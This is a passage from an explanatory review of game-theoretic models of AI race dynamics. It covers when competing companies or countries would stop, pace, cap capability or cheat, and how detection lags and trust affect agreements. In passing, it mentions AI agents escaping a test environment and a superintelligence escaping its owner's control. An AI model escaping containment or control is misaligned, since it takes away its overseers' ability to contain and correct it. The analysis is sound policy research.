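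The threshold stays the same if AI progress speeds up and α, β and λ all rise in proportion. If all three were ten times as high, a company would still be willing to stop first with a lag of up to 15 years. But with an average lag of a month, the chance that disaster comes before the news would rise from 8% in the original example to 45%. Passing the threshold means the companies will eventually stop, but possibly too late.

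### When a rival might never stop

The third version adds the chance that a rival is stubborn, as in Kreps and Wilson's reputation model. Trust here is each company's estimate of the chance that its rival is ordinary, meaning that it will stop when it learns that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh called this "trust" in an earlier version of their paper and later renamed it "perceived rationality". They express it as odds, the chance that the rival is ordinary divided by the chance that it is stubborn. Odds of 0.09 mean that a company sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is ordinary.

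Ordinary companies can end the race by stopping on an agreed date or by having one of them stop first. With an agreed date, each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other stopped. Waiting for proof keeps a company from stopping alone if its rival is stubborn, but if the rival is ordinary and has stopped, it prolongs the danger until the news arrives. Faster detection shortens this wait, which makes breaking the agreement less dangerous.

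A company that stops first risks facing a stubborn rival that keeps going. But it may also end the race, because an ordinary rival will stop once it learns that the first company has. Faster detection helps here because the ordinary rival stops sooner.

When detection is fairly slow, these two effects create three zones. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With medium trust, both stopping together and racing forever are equilibria, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

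The next table uses the same example with odds of 0.09. Values are again in years of current profit, averaged over the chances that the rival is ordinary or stubborn. The second and third columns assume that an ordinary rival stops on the agreed date.

| Average detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Go first | Race forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
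| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If it takes 40 months to prove that a company has stopped, the companies can keep an agreement to stop on the same date, because waiting for proof isn't worthwhile. If it takes 12 months, waiting for proof is better than stopping on the agreed date, but stopping first is still worse than racing forever. Neither way of stopping works, so disaster is certain. If it takes 6 months, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing.

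The first change comes at a detection rate of about 0.43 a year, or an average lag of 2.3 years. The second comes at about 1.79 a year, or a lag of just under seven months. Better monitoring that cut the lag from three years to one would therefore rule out the only agreement that could have worked. A further cut, past the second threshold, would restore a joint stop, but with one company stopping first and the other following.

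The restored stop is far from guaranteed. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the chance of two ordinary companies racing forever is at most the square of the ratio of the odds needed for stopping first to the actual odds. In this example, that upper limit is about 90% with a six-month detection lag and still 30% with immediate detection. Two ordinary companies always stop in some equilibria, but they would have to settle which one stops first.

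Faster detection can do this much harm only within a narrow range of trust. With these values, each company must put the probability that the other is ordinary between about 7% and 12% for a joint stop to disappear completely and then return. Companies that distrustful would be unlikely to be negotiating. But the range depends on the hazard. If the hazard were 0.55 instead of 1, the same calculation would give a range of about 53% to 57%, which is a more plausible level of doubt.

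Even when companies trust each other more, fast detection makes an agreed date harder to keep. With a hazard of 1 and a 50% chance that the rival is ordinary, a company does better to wait for proof that the rival has stopped than to stop on the date if the average detection lag is below about 34 days. With a 95% chance, waiting is better only if the average lag is under two days. Companies that trust each other this much would still be willing to stop first, so the race need not continue. An agreement could name the company that stops first and have the other follow once it has proof, so that they don't both wait.

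A stubborn company keeps going until disaster strikes, whatever the ordinary companies do. If each of two companies has a 95% chance of being ordinary, the chance that at least one is stubborn is about 10%. Trust and fast detection can't reduce this part of the risk, because neither makes a stubborn company stop.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that a company counts a disaster only as lost profit. A company whose progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year continues until the hazard reaches 0.5 a year, which is a 39% chance of disaster within a year. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, puts the highest risk consistent with established policy on radiation at about 10^-15 a year, even if the lives of future generations count for nothing. The company in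 the model accepts a hazard about 500 trillion times as high.

Companies that care about other people would stop earlier. Suppose a company values its future profits after stopping at V, and the harm a disaster would do to other people at D. The hazard at which it stops then falls from α to α × V/(V + D). If D is nine times V, the company stops at a hazard of 0.05 a year instead of 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh also note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that companies would find restraint easier if they took losses to society into account.

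In some models, the size of the loss doesn't affect a company's choice. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a company compares the payoff from deploying artificial general intelligence first with the payoff from following its rival. The expected loss from ruin is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and even an enormous loss does not delay deployment. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company can end the danger by stopping if its rival then stops too, so the size of the loss does affect its choice. Concern for humanity therefore slows a company down only if the company believes its own restraint would change the outcome.

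The backward-induction proof also requires the companies to agree on the hazard. Suppose both gain at a rate of 0.5 a year from progress, but A thinks the hazard is 0.6 and B thinks it is 0.4. If B sees A stop, it continues anyway because it still expects to gain, so the last step of the proof fails. A can't tell a rival that underestimates the danger from a stubborn one, at least until the hazard rises enough that the first kind would stop. This makes low trust easier to imagine, since well-intentioned AI companies could still disagree about the risk.

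Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the danger ends when both companies stop. In an appendix, they consider a hazard that stays at its peak level forever, so that stopping prevents only further increases. A small advance then raises the hazard permanently, and a company stops when the proportional gain in profit falls below λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. In the earlier example with competition for customers, the hazard grows by about 40% a year, so this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while the gain from progress for two companies that are level stays at 0.8. The upper limit therefore disappears, even with immediate detection. If existing models remain dangerous after development stops, the case for expecting rivals to stop by themselves is much weaker.

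The appendix also covers the case where the hazard rises with the number of companies still racing. The guaranteed upper limit is then the point at which a company racing alone would stop, and it gets no tighter however much danger the second company adds.

The result for immediate detection still holds with more than two companies, but the results for detection lags and trust apply only to two. Having more companies also makes it more likely that at least one is stubborn. If each of four companies has a 95% chance of being ordinary, the chance that at least one is stubborn is 19%. The companies' resources may matter as well. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race in which companies choose once between speed and safety. They find that above a critical market size, companies race even though success has a negative expected value. Giving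 each company more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it makes a successful race more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

A company in the model can never restart, which makes stopping alone very costly. In the example, it costs a company about 0.44 years' profit compared with racing forever, and the odds the company needs before it will go first are proportional to that cost. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops first, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if the others don't follow. If a chance to restart halved the cost of stopping alone, a company would need only half the odds. But if its rival could restart too, a joint stop would no longer guarantee a safe income.

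Irving also doubts that companies would respond to each other as such models require, because a promise to pause if others do would make a company act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence", which companies tend not to do. In *Racing to Ruin*, news of a stop is always conclusive, and an ordinary company acts on it immediately. A company that spent three months deciding whether its rival had really stopped would add those months to the lag, even if the news arrived on the first day.

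## Models in which companies can slow down, cap capability and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that stopping is final. In their model, either of two companies can change speed, pause or resume at any moment. They ask when companies that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

### How the model works

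The safety threshold represents the state of safety research and the institutions around it. It rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed, whatever the companies do, and they can advance along it without risk. Once the frontier passes the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits, as in *Racing to Ruin*. The hazard stays level or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. If the companies then pause, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

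As in the earlier model, a company's profit rises at rate α when it develops at full speed and falls at rate β when its rival does, and companies discount future profit at rate r. Here α is greater than β, so both companies earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing in this model, so the commercial contest is left out.

The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing forever from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the real hazard. If the real hazard is constant above the threshold, the two are equal. If it rises, the effective hazard is an average over the whole race that gives more weight to the early part, because companies discount the future and may not survive to the later part.

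For two companies that start level at the threshold, in units of current profit,

value of both racing = 1/(r − α + β + effective hazard)

value of both pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Companies that pace grow at only g times full speed, but they face no hazard.

### Three regimes

If both companies slow from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)α of profit growth from its own progress and regains (1 − g)β because its rival has slowed too, a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below that loss, racing is worth more than pacing. Either company can secure at least the racing value by racing alone, so no promise to pace can last.

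A company that slows while its rival races loses the full (1 − g)α. If the effective hazard exceeds this loss, a leader gains by slowing even if its rival never does. Universal racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Is racing forever an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
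| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The middle band is (1 − g)β wide, so it widens as rivals take more business from each other. Pacing remains possible in this model when competition for customers is fierce, but the outcome depends more on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies all favor pacing.

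In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and r is 3. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 to each company, and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.3448. Both companies would prefer to pace, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

### Why a leader won't slow down alone

Suppose the leader is at the threshold and 0.10 ahead of its rival. If it slows to speed 1/2 while the rival runs at full speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the present value of the leader's profit shrinks at a rate of r + β − gα = 3, so this period is worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/3 = 0.150. The value of everything afterward is multiplied by e^(−0.6) = 0.549.

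| What the leader does | Value to the leader |
| --- | --- |
| Races from the start | 0.3448 |
| Slows until the rival draws level, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Slows until the rival draws level, then both pace | 0.3699 |

If the leader slows down against a rival that always races, it gains a short safe interval but gives up its lead. This leaves it 1.5% worse off, so it rejects the slowdown. The loss is small because the leader can resume. By the same figures, a leader that saw more than about a 17% chance of the rival joining in would do better to try. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which rivals do slow down when one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously.

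The leader has to let its rival catch up because danger depends only on the frontier. A follower that races while it is behind earns more without adding to the danger, so it has no reason to slow down until it catches up. An agreement that froze the ranking would require the follower to give up progress without making anyone safer.

In the example, a leading company prefers letting its rival catch up to racing forever only if its lead is no more than about 0.29, because a larger lead is too valuable to give up. If the frontier is already past the threshold, the companies must pause until safety catches up, and if it is far enough past, they would rather keep racing. With these numbers, two level companies would still pause at up to about 0.65 past the threshold. A race that began at the threshold would have more than a 90% chance of disaster before getting that far, so in this case the companies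 would still prefer a joint pause very late in the race. Fudenberg and Koh also find cases in which a company with a lead races further past the threshold before pausing.

### Enforcing a slow pace by threatening to race

In the simplest agreement, both companies pace until either one breaches, and then both race forever. If each sees the other's progress immediately, a company that cheats gains no lead worth having and exchanges pacing, worth 0.4, for racing, worth 0.3448. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this agreement holds whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing to both companies at every point along the path.

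A company must also be willing to carry out the threat. This holds if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example, because a company facing a rival that races would then lose more growth by slowing down than it gained in safety. At higher hazards the threat could be a bluff, because a company in front would prefer to slow down. Pacing still survives there because a company that broke away would put itself in danger that outweighed the extra progress, even if its rival did nothing.

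In the worked example, the hazard rises without limit as the frontier advances, so it eventually exceeds 1 and the proof for the threat of permanent racing doesn't apply. A milder response still supports pacing. After a small breach, the rival races only until it catches up, while the company that broke away waits, and then both pace again.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion about very high risk. The paper models two countries that pause AI development and threaten to restart if the other cheats. In a scenario where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leading country would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating, so its threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, which makes the threat credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then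 hold only until month 10.4.

The two models differ because in Gan's game, a country that cheats without a response ends up better off than under the pause. It wins strategic control, and the risk is lower with one country racing than with two. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when risk is high, racing alone is not worth the risk even if no one responds. So whether extreme danger protects an agreement depends on whether a country tempted to cheat believes it could race alone and survive.

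Companies can also use the threat of racing to sustain an arrangement less safe than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if α is greater than r plus the hazard, two companies can both earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. The frontier still passes the threshold, so an agreement that suits every company need not keep the public safe. This arrangement requires companies more patient than those in the worked example.

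### When new models stay hidden

AI companies use their systems internally before releasing them. Another version of the model therefore assumes that each company's progress stays hidden for a fixed deployment lag, L, and that a system brings neither profit nor danger until the lag ends. A company that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival then races at the same speed but never catches up, so the company that cheated earns the higher profit until disaster strikes.

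The theorem on lags covers intermediate risk only if the hazard has a ceiling below (1 − g)α. The next table therefore replaces the example's rising hazard with a constant one and keeps the other numbers.

| Hazard whenever the frontier is past safety | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Lag as a share of the average time to disaster in a race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
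| 0.8 | 0.35 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 83% |
| 1 or more | Any lag | – |

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing can hold only if a company's cheating is discovered before its lead exceeds 0.30. With a larger lead, the prize would outweigh the loss from the race that follows. At a hazard of 1 or more, the detection lag doesn't matter, because a company would lose by racing ahead even if nobody ever noticed. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so quick disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

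These lags are measured relative to the rates in the model, not in months or years. If every rate were ten times as high, the longest allowable lag would be a tenth as long, so faster AI progress would require faster disclosure. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the AI testing organization METR, inside companies to follow their unreleased work. A shorter lag never hurts in this model, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster detection could undermine a stopping date agreed between companies that distrusted each other.

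The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment casts doubt on the assumption that hidden models are harmless. If models become dangerous before release, cheating is less attractive and companies can tolerate a longer lag. But a hidden model may also speed up its maker's research, which would let a cheating company build a bigger lead in the same time.

### A fixed cap or a rising one

The formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can be used to compare two types of capability cap, though the paper doesn't do so itself. Suppose both companies agree to a cap at today's safety threshold. If the cap rises with safety, keeping to it is the same as pacing and is worth 0.4. If the cap never moves, profits are safe but don't grow, and keeping to it is worth 1/r = 0.3333. Racing is worth more, at 0.3448, so each company would break the fixed cap even if doing so were detected immediately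 and led to a race.

A fixed cap is worth keeping at the start only if the effective hazard is at least α − β, which is 1 in the example and twice what a rising cap needs. Even then, a permanent cap would eventually fail. As safety moved further beyond the cap, a company that breached it could advance for longer without risk, until the breach became worthwhile.

A cap that rises in steps can work if the steps are short. If both companies repeatedly pause for 0.1 units of time and then race until they reach the threshold again, the agreement is worth 0.39, which is close to the value of continuous pacing. Regular reviews are probably also easier to run than a limit that moves every day.

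Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also derive a moving cap, but in their model a regulator sets it for one company that may know more about the technology and care less about its harms. Both learn about the dangers partly as the company scales the technology up and partly by waiting. The regulator does best in the worst case by limiting how far the company may scale up at each date and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only robust rule that the regulator would never later want to replace. Because the regulator can enforce its limit, the result doesn't show whether rivals would keep to one voluntarily.

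In Gan's model, a pause in frontier development becomes harder to sustain over time because computing power keeps growing. A follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in and 5.7 months if it began two years in. The visible gap stays the same, but each country has less time to discover a breach and respond, so it needs more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit of cooperating after month 18.9. Halving that cost delays this point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

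Letting the cap rise would make complying with it more rewarding, but compute would keep growing, which would make a secret sprint faster. The parties to an agreement might also need to limit compute, or spend more on monitoring each year.

Gan also finds that agreements are harder to sustain between near equals. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, equality helps because neither company has a lead to give up. Both effects could be real, since companies that are level have more reason to sign an agreement but less time to react if someone breaks it.

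### Safety progress, more companies and an uncertain threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises by itself, but in practice companies do much of the research that moves it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes safety knowledge depend on how much compute a lab devotes to safety. Returns diminish quickly, so a lab that puts all of its compute into safety, instead of the usual 5%, gains safety knowledge only about 2.7 times as fast.

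Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. The necessary research would take at least 17.2 months if all compute went to safety research, and the schedule allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

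The speed of safety research could determine whether companies pace or race. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, pacing is an equilibrium at any g above 0.1, and racing stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds 0.55. A modest increase from the example's 0.5 would therefore rule out universal racing. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows slowly enough as the frontier advances, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to full speed.

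Companies may underinvest in safety research because it also protects their rivals. An agreement could require them to do this research. In Gan's model of two countries, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9 if the follower makes a verified commitment to match the leader's safety research.

More companies would probably make pacing harder. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. In the two-company model's terms, g would fall. Every follower would also have to catch up before it had reason to slow, and one company that never slowed would push the frontier past the threshold for everyone.

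Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies can see where the threshold is. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) shows that a treaty can easily coordinate countries if they know which level of emissions triggers a catastrophe and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. Coordination typically collapses when countries are uncertain where the threshold lies, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference. AI companies don't know where their threshold lies, and they can't even agree on a unit for measuring safety. If one company honestly believes that safety has advanced further than its rival thinks it has, its next model will look like a breach to the rival and could start the race that both wanted to avoid.

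Cautious companies would pace some distance below the estimated threshold, but the margin can't be very wide. In the worked example, a breach becomes profitable if the margin exceeds about 0.11, which safety research covers in 0.22 units of time, because a company could race through the margin without risk before the danger began. The incentive to breach is strongest for a company that is sure where the threshold is. A company that shares the others' doubt would see some danger inside the margin too, so it could accept a wider margin.

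## Models of unequal rivals and of a race with a finishing line

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which any team can gain speed by giving up safety. If the teams know each other's abilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by "enmity", capped at 100%. Enmity is the share of the prize a team misses out on when another team wins safely.

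In Fudenberg and Koh's models, nobody wins outright, so a company that falls behind still earns a profit. In a race with a finishing line, coming second may be worth nothing. Most models of such a race are about countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies that expect a single winner.

### What the frontrunner and the laggard each need

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two countries that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. Each country chooses once between racing and pausing (a moratorium), and a safe win is worth 1.

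| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Δ | The frontrunner's lead | 0, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| W | Share of the prize that the loser misses out on | 1 |
| σ | How easily luck can overturn a lead | 0.2 |
| s | Chance that a country that raced and won avoids disaster | 0.85 |
| C | Cost of a disaster, as a multiple of the value of a safe win | Varies |

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas someone always builds it, and σ only affects how often the country behind wins. A country that pauses and still wins is certain to avoid disaster, but it gives up a speed boost, B = (1 − s)/σ.

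If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard prefers to pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1,

where P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the frontrunner races, the laggard still prefers to pause when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

The frontrunner's two conditions are the same, except that its chance of losing, 1 − P, replaces P. A frontrunner with a big lead would probably win anyway, so it gains little by rushing. The laggard gains more from speed, so only a worse disaster will make it pause.

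The next table gives the lowest C at which each country pauses.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both act alike | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontrunner pauses if the laggard does | 0.76 | 0.33 | Any |
| Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does | 0.76 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | 2.16 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | 2.16 | 2.94 | 3.63 |

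In the middle column, both countries race if C is below 1.19. Between 1.19 and 1.39, it is an equilibrium for both to pause and also for both to race. Above 1.39, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

With the larger lead, when C is between 0.70 and 1.57, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. They also write that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the countries are neck and neck. But under their formulas, a joint race remains the only equilibrium until C reaches 1.19 in the middle column, compared with 0.76 at parity.

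These thresholds are surprisingly low. If a disaster were nine times as bad as winning is good, each country would pause in every column, even if its rival raced. The thresholds are low largely because σ is 0.2. At that value, a frontrunner in the middle column that pauses while the laggard races still wins 44% of the time. If σ were 0.1 and the lead the same, the laggard would join a pause only if C were at least 2.79, and would pause alone only if C were at least 13.4.

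The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger. If a pause cut the risk only from 15% to 10%, the laggard's threshold for joining would rise from 1.19 to 1.48. The increase is modest because, in this model, a smaller difference in safety also means a smaller difference in speed.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a disaster as seriously harmful, and they cite polls, summits and a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures. These show growing concern, but not how a government would weigh a disaster against winning.

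### Caution, speed and the number of competitors

In RAND's model, two identical countries choose at the same time between a cautious baseline and an accelerated program. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it gets a payoff of A while the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still builds AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

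A country that accelerates while its rival is cautious raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the cost, c, and a coordination game if it is less than c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. When c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When c is 30, each prefers to be cautious if the other is.

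But in RAND's model, a joint race is an equilibrium however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both will incur c in full anyway, so the other might as well accelerate too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's caution affects the danger, so a country that pauses makes a disaster less likely even if its rival races. The prospect of a very harmful disaster can therefore rule out a joint race in their model but not in RAND's.

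Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms instead of countries. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe if it wins. This trade-off makes a race riskier when more firms take part, and in a big enough market, firms race even at an expected loss. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would still suffer if a catastrophe happened, so it may as well race and hope to win.

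If more firms mean more danger, merging labs is safer than keeping them separate, at least if the merged company keeps the resources of both. UChicago Harris reports that in some markets, especially those with few players, giving firms more resources may improve safety because they can then pursue both safety and speed, so the findings don't simply support tighter limits on compute. A public project that put safety first could also make private firms more cautious. A firm that asks for regulation while racing need not be a hypocrite, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on it to cut corners.

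### The objection that the game ends

Repeated contests can sustain cooperation because rivals can retaliate against a cheater later. Critics of a pause object that AGI could end the contest. If the first company or country to build it gains an advantage that rivals can never overcome, those rivals cannot retaliate. A cheater that could build AGI in secret would fear no punishment, and since everyone knows this, each has a reason to cheat before the others do.

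Hunter Ash, a skeptic quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. With AGI, he writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still fire back, but one that loses the race to AGI can't respond by building its own.

The objection is weaker if the timing of the finish is uncertain. Rivals can still cooperate in a contest that will certainly end someday, as long as it is likely enough to last until one side can respond to the other's defection. In a second version of RAND's model, the countries choose again in every round, each with some chance that AGI arrives and the game ends. They agree to be cautious, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from the next round on.

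This example uses the numbers above, with c at 10, and assumes that caution and speed earn the same until AGI arrives. A cheater gets its advantage of 24 only if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats. After that, its rival accelerates too, and both eventually lose 10. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that AGI arrives within a round is above 10/24, or about 42%.

A round here is the time a rival needs to discover the breach and respond. If that takes six months and AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds is 26%, and the agreement holds. At 10% a month, that chance rises to 47%, and the agreement fails. For AI companies the limit is probably stricter, because a faster company would also win customers before anyone reached AGI.

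The objection applies again if both sides can foresee a date after which the chance per round will stay above 42%. Both know they will accelerate from then on whatever happens before, so a threat to accelerate has no effect in the round before that date. Both therefore accelerate in that round too and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. A slowdown enforced only by threats could therefore fail well before anyone is near the finishing line.

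### Stopping without the threat of punishment

No punishment is necessary if winning the race is not worth the risk. With c at 30 in RAND's example, a country expects 54 from accelerating against a cautious rival and 60 from mutual caution, so it would do worse by cheating even if nobody found out. The end of the game doesn't matter, because complying is in each side's own interest.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing also makes racing dangerous. Advocates of a race say that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any rival's military. But a technology that powerful would also be deadly to its owner if it escaped control. Rivals might attack data centers to stop it from being completed, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. The threat of attack applies more to countries than to companies, but the other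 two dangers apply to both.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They argue that verification need not be close to perfect, because a joint stop is so much better than a race. In their illustration, a joint stop is worth 10 to each side and a joint race is worth 1. If only one side stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. (Their printed table has these last two figures reversed, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a side should stop if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will.

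In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, and would stop only if it were more than 90% confident that China wouldn't build it.

The two answers differ so much because in the first a race is nearly worthless to everyone, while in the second a country at the finishing line expects a 90% chance of success. If countries can reach an agreement at 11% confidence but not at 80%, agreeing early is much better.

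The more a company fears losing, the more confident it also needs to be that its rival will stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that the risk at which a joint stop becomes an equilibrium doesn't depend on how bad losing is, because a company that cheats while its rival has stopped can't lose the race. But a company that stops while its rival continues can lose. In the earlier coordination game, with a 25% risk of disaster, each company should stop if it is at least 33% confident that the other will. If the harm from losing to a rival's safe AI were 400 instead of 100, it would have to be at least 56% confident.

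### Whether the laggard should stop first

A leader that slows down alone risks losing its lead, so one argument is that the laggard should stop first. If the laggard can't win, it can only influence whether the leader wins hurriedly or carefully. By stopping visibly, it gives the leader time to work on safety. The leader would win either way and would rather win safely, so it slows down too.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows when a laggard gains by falling further behind. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so that a rival's safe win is worth half as much to a team as its own. The leader takes enough risk to stay ahead and has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, so the laggard's expected payoff is 0.3. If the laggard falls back until the lead is 0.5, the leader can be completely safe, and the laggard's payoff rises to 0.5. But if enmity is 1, the laggard gets nothing in either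 case and has no reason to fall back.

For a slowdown to hold, the laggard must have almost no chance of winning, prefer the leader's success to a disaster, and expect little benefit from a second-best AI of its own. The leader must be able to confirm that the laggard has stopped and to stay ahead if the laggard starts again. It must also believe that extra time would reduce the danger enough to justify the delay. With several laggards, all of them may have to stop.

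These conditions are hard to meet. A leader could meet the first by racing harder, but that is itself dangerous. If progress comes in jumps, the leader can't be sure of staying ahead. A short pause may also not be long enough to make the technology safe.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the laggard has less reason to pause than the frontrunner, because it always has some chance of overtaking and its haste does no harm unless it wins. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a follower has no reason to slow down while it is behind. The argument for a laggard to stop works only if its pursuit makes the leader careless.

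### Why the models disagree

The biggest disagreement is about whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it doesn't, because if one company holds back, a rival deploys AGI at the same risk. Suppose deployment costs 10, success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each company 1,000. The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 100 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the other expects −200, so each company prefers to deploy first even though it expects a loss.

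If both waited, each would get 0, but the model doesn't include that option. The paper justifies this by saying that RAND asks what countries would choose before a race, whereas here the race is already underway and each side assumes its rival will rush. That assumption is reasonable if the sides can't communicate or observe each other. It is harder to defend for companies negotiating a slowdown, since the talks are meant to change what each expects the others to do.

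Different beliefs about safety can make this worse. If a company thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, it sees going first as preventing an expected loss of 100. It would deploy even if AGI were commercially worthless, and it would be more eager to go first the worse it expected a disaster to be. But if it thought its rival's AI was safer by the same margin, it would prefer to let the rival win. Outside safety evaluations that both companies trusted could therefore matter as much as knowing whether a rival had stopped.

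In RAND's model, a bigger prize makes a joint stop harder because it widens the gap between A and B. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the danger grows with the prize. The threshold for a stable joint stop depends on the ratio of the prize to the loss in a disaster, so a larger prize favors racing only if it grows faster than that loss.

How much the loser keeps matters in all of these models. In the middle column of Roussel and colleagues' example, letting the loser keep 30% of the prize lowers the laggard's threshold for joining a pause from 1.19 to 0.53. In RAND's example, raising B from 20 to 60 halves the cost needed to make the game a coordination game, from 24 to 12. But in the preemption example, the loser would have to keep about 44% of the prize before a company preferred to let its rival go first.

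*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize. Early in a race, a leader can learn from monitoring that its rival is far behind and take more time over safety. Near the end, the laggard can learn that it is about to lose everything, and may respond by deploying an unsafe system first. It would have less reason to do so if it were sure of a large share of the prize.

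## Tests of the theory in laboratories and in shrinking industries

The models assume that rivals calculate their chances correctly and expect each other to do the same. Economists have tested this assumption for the commercial contest by having volunteers play small wars of attrition for money and by studying how firms left industries that were losing customers. Experiments on climate cooperation are more like the safety contest, because everyone in a group loses if its members don't hold back enough.

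### When people give up in the laboratory

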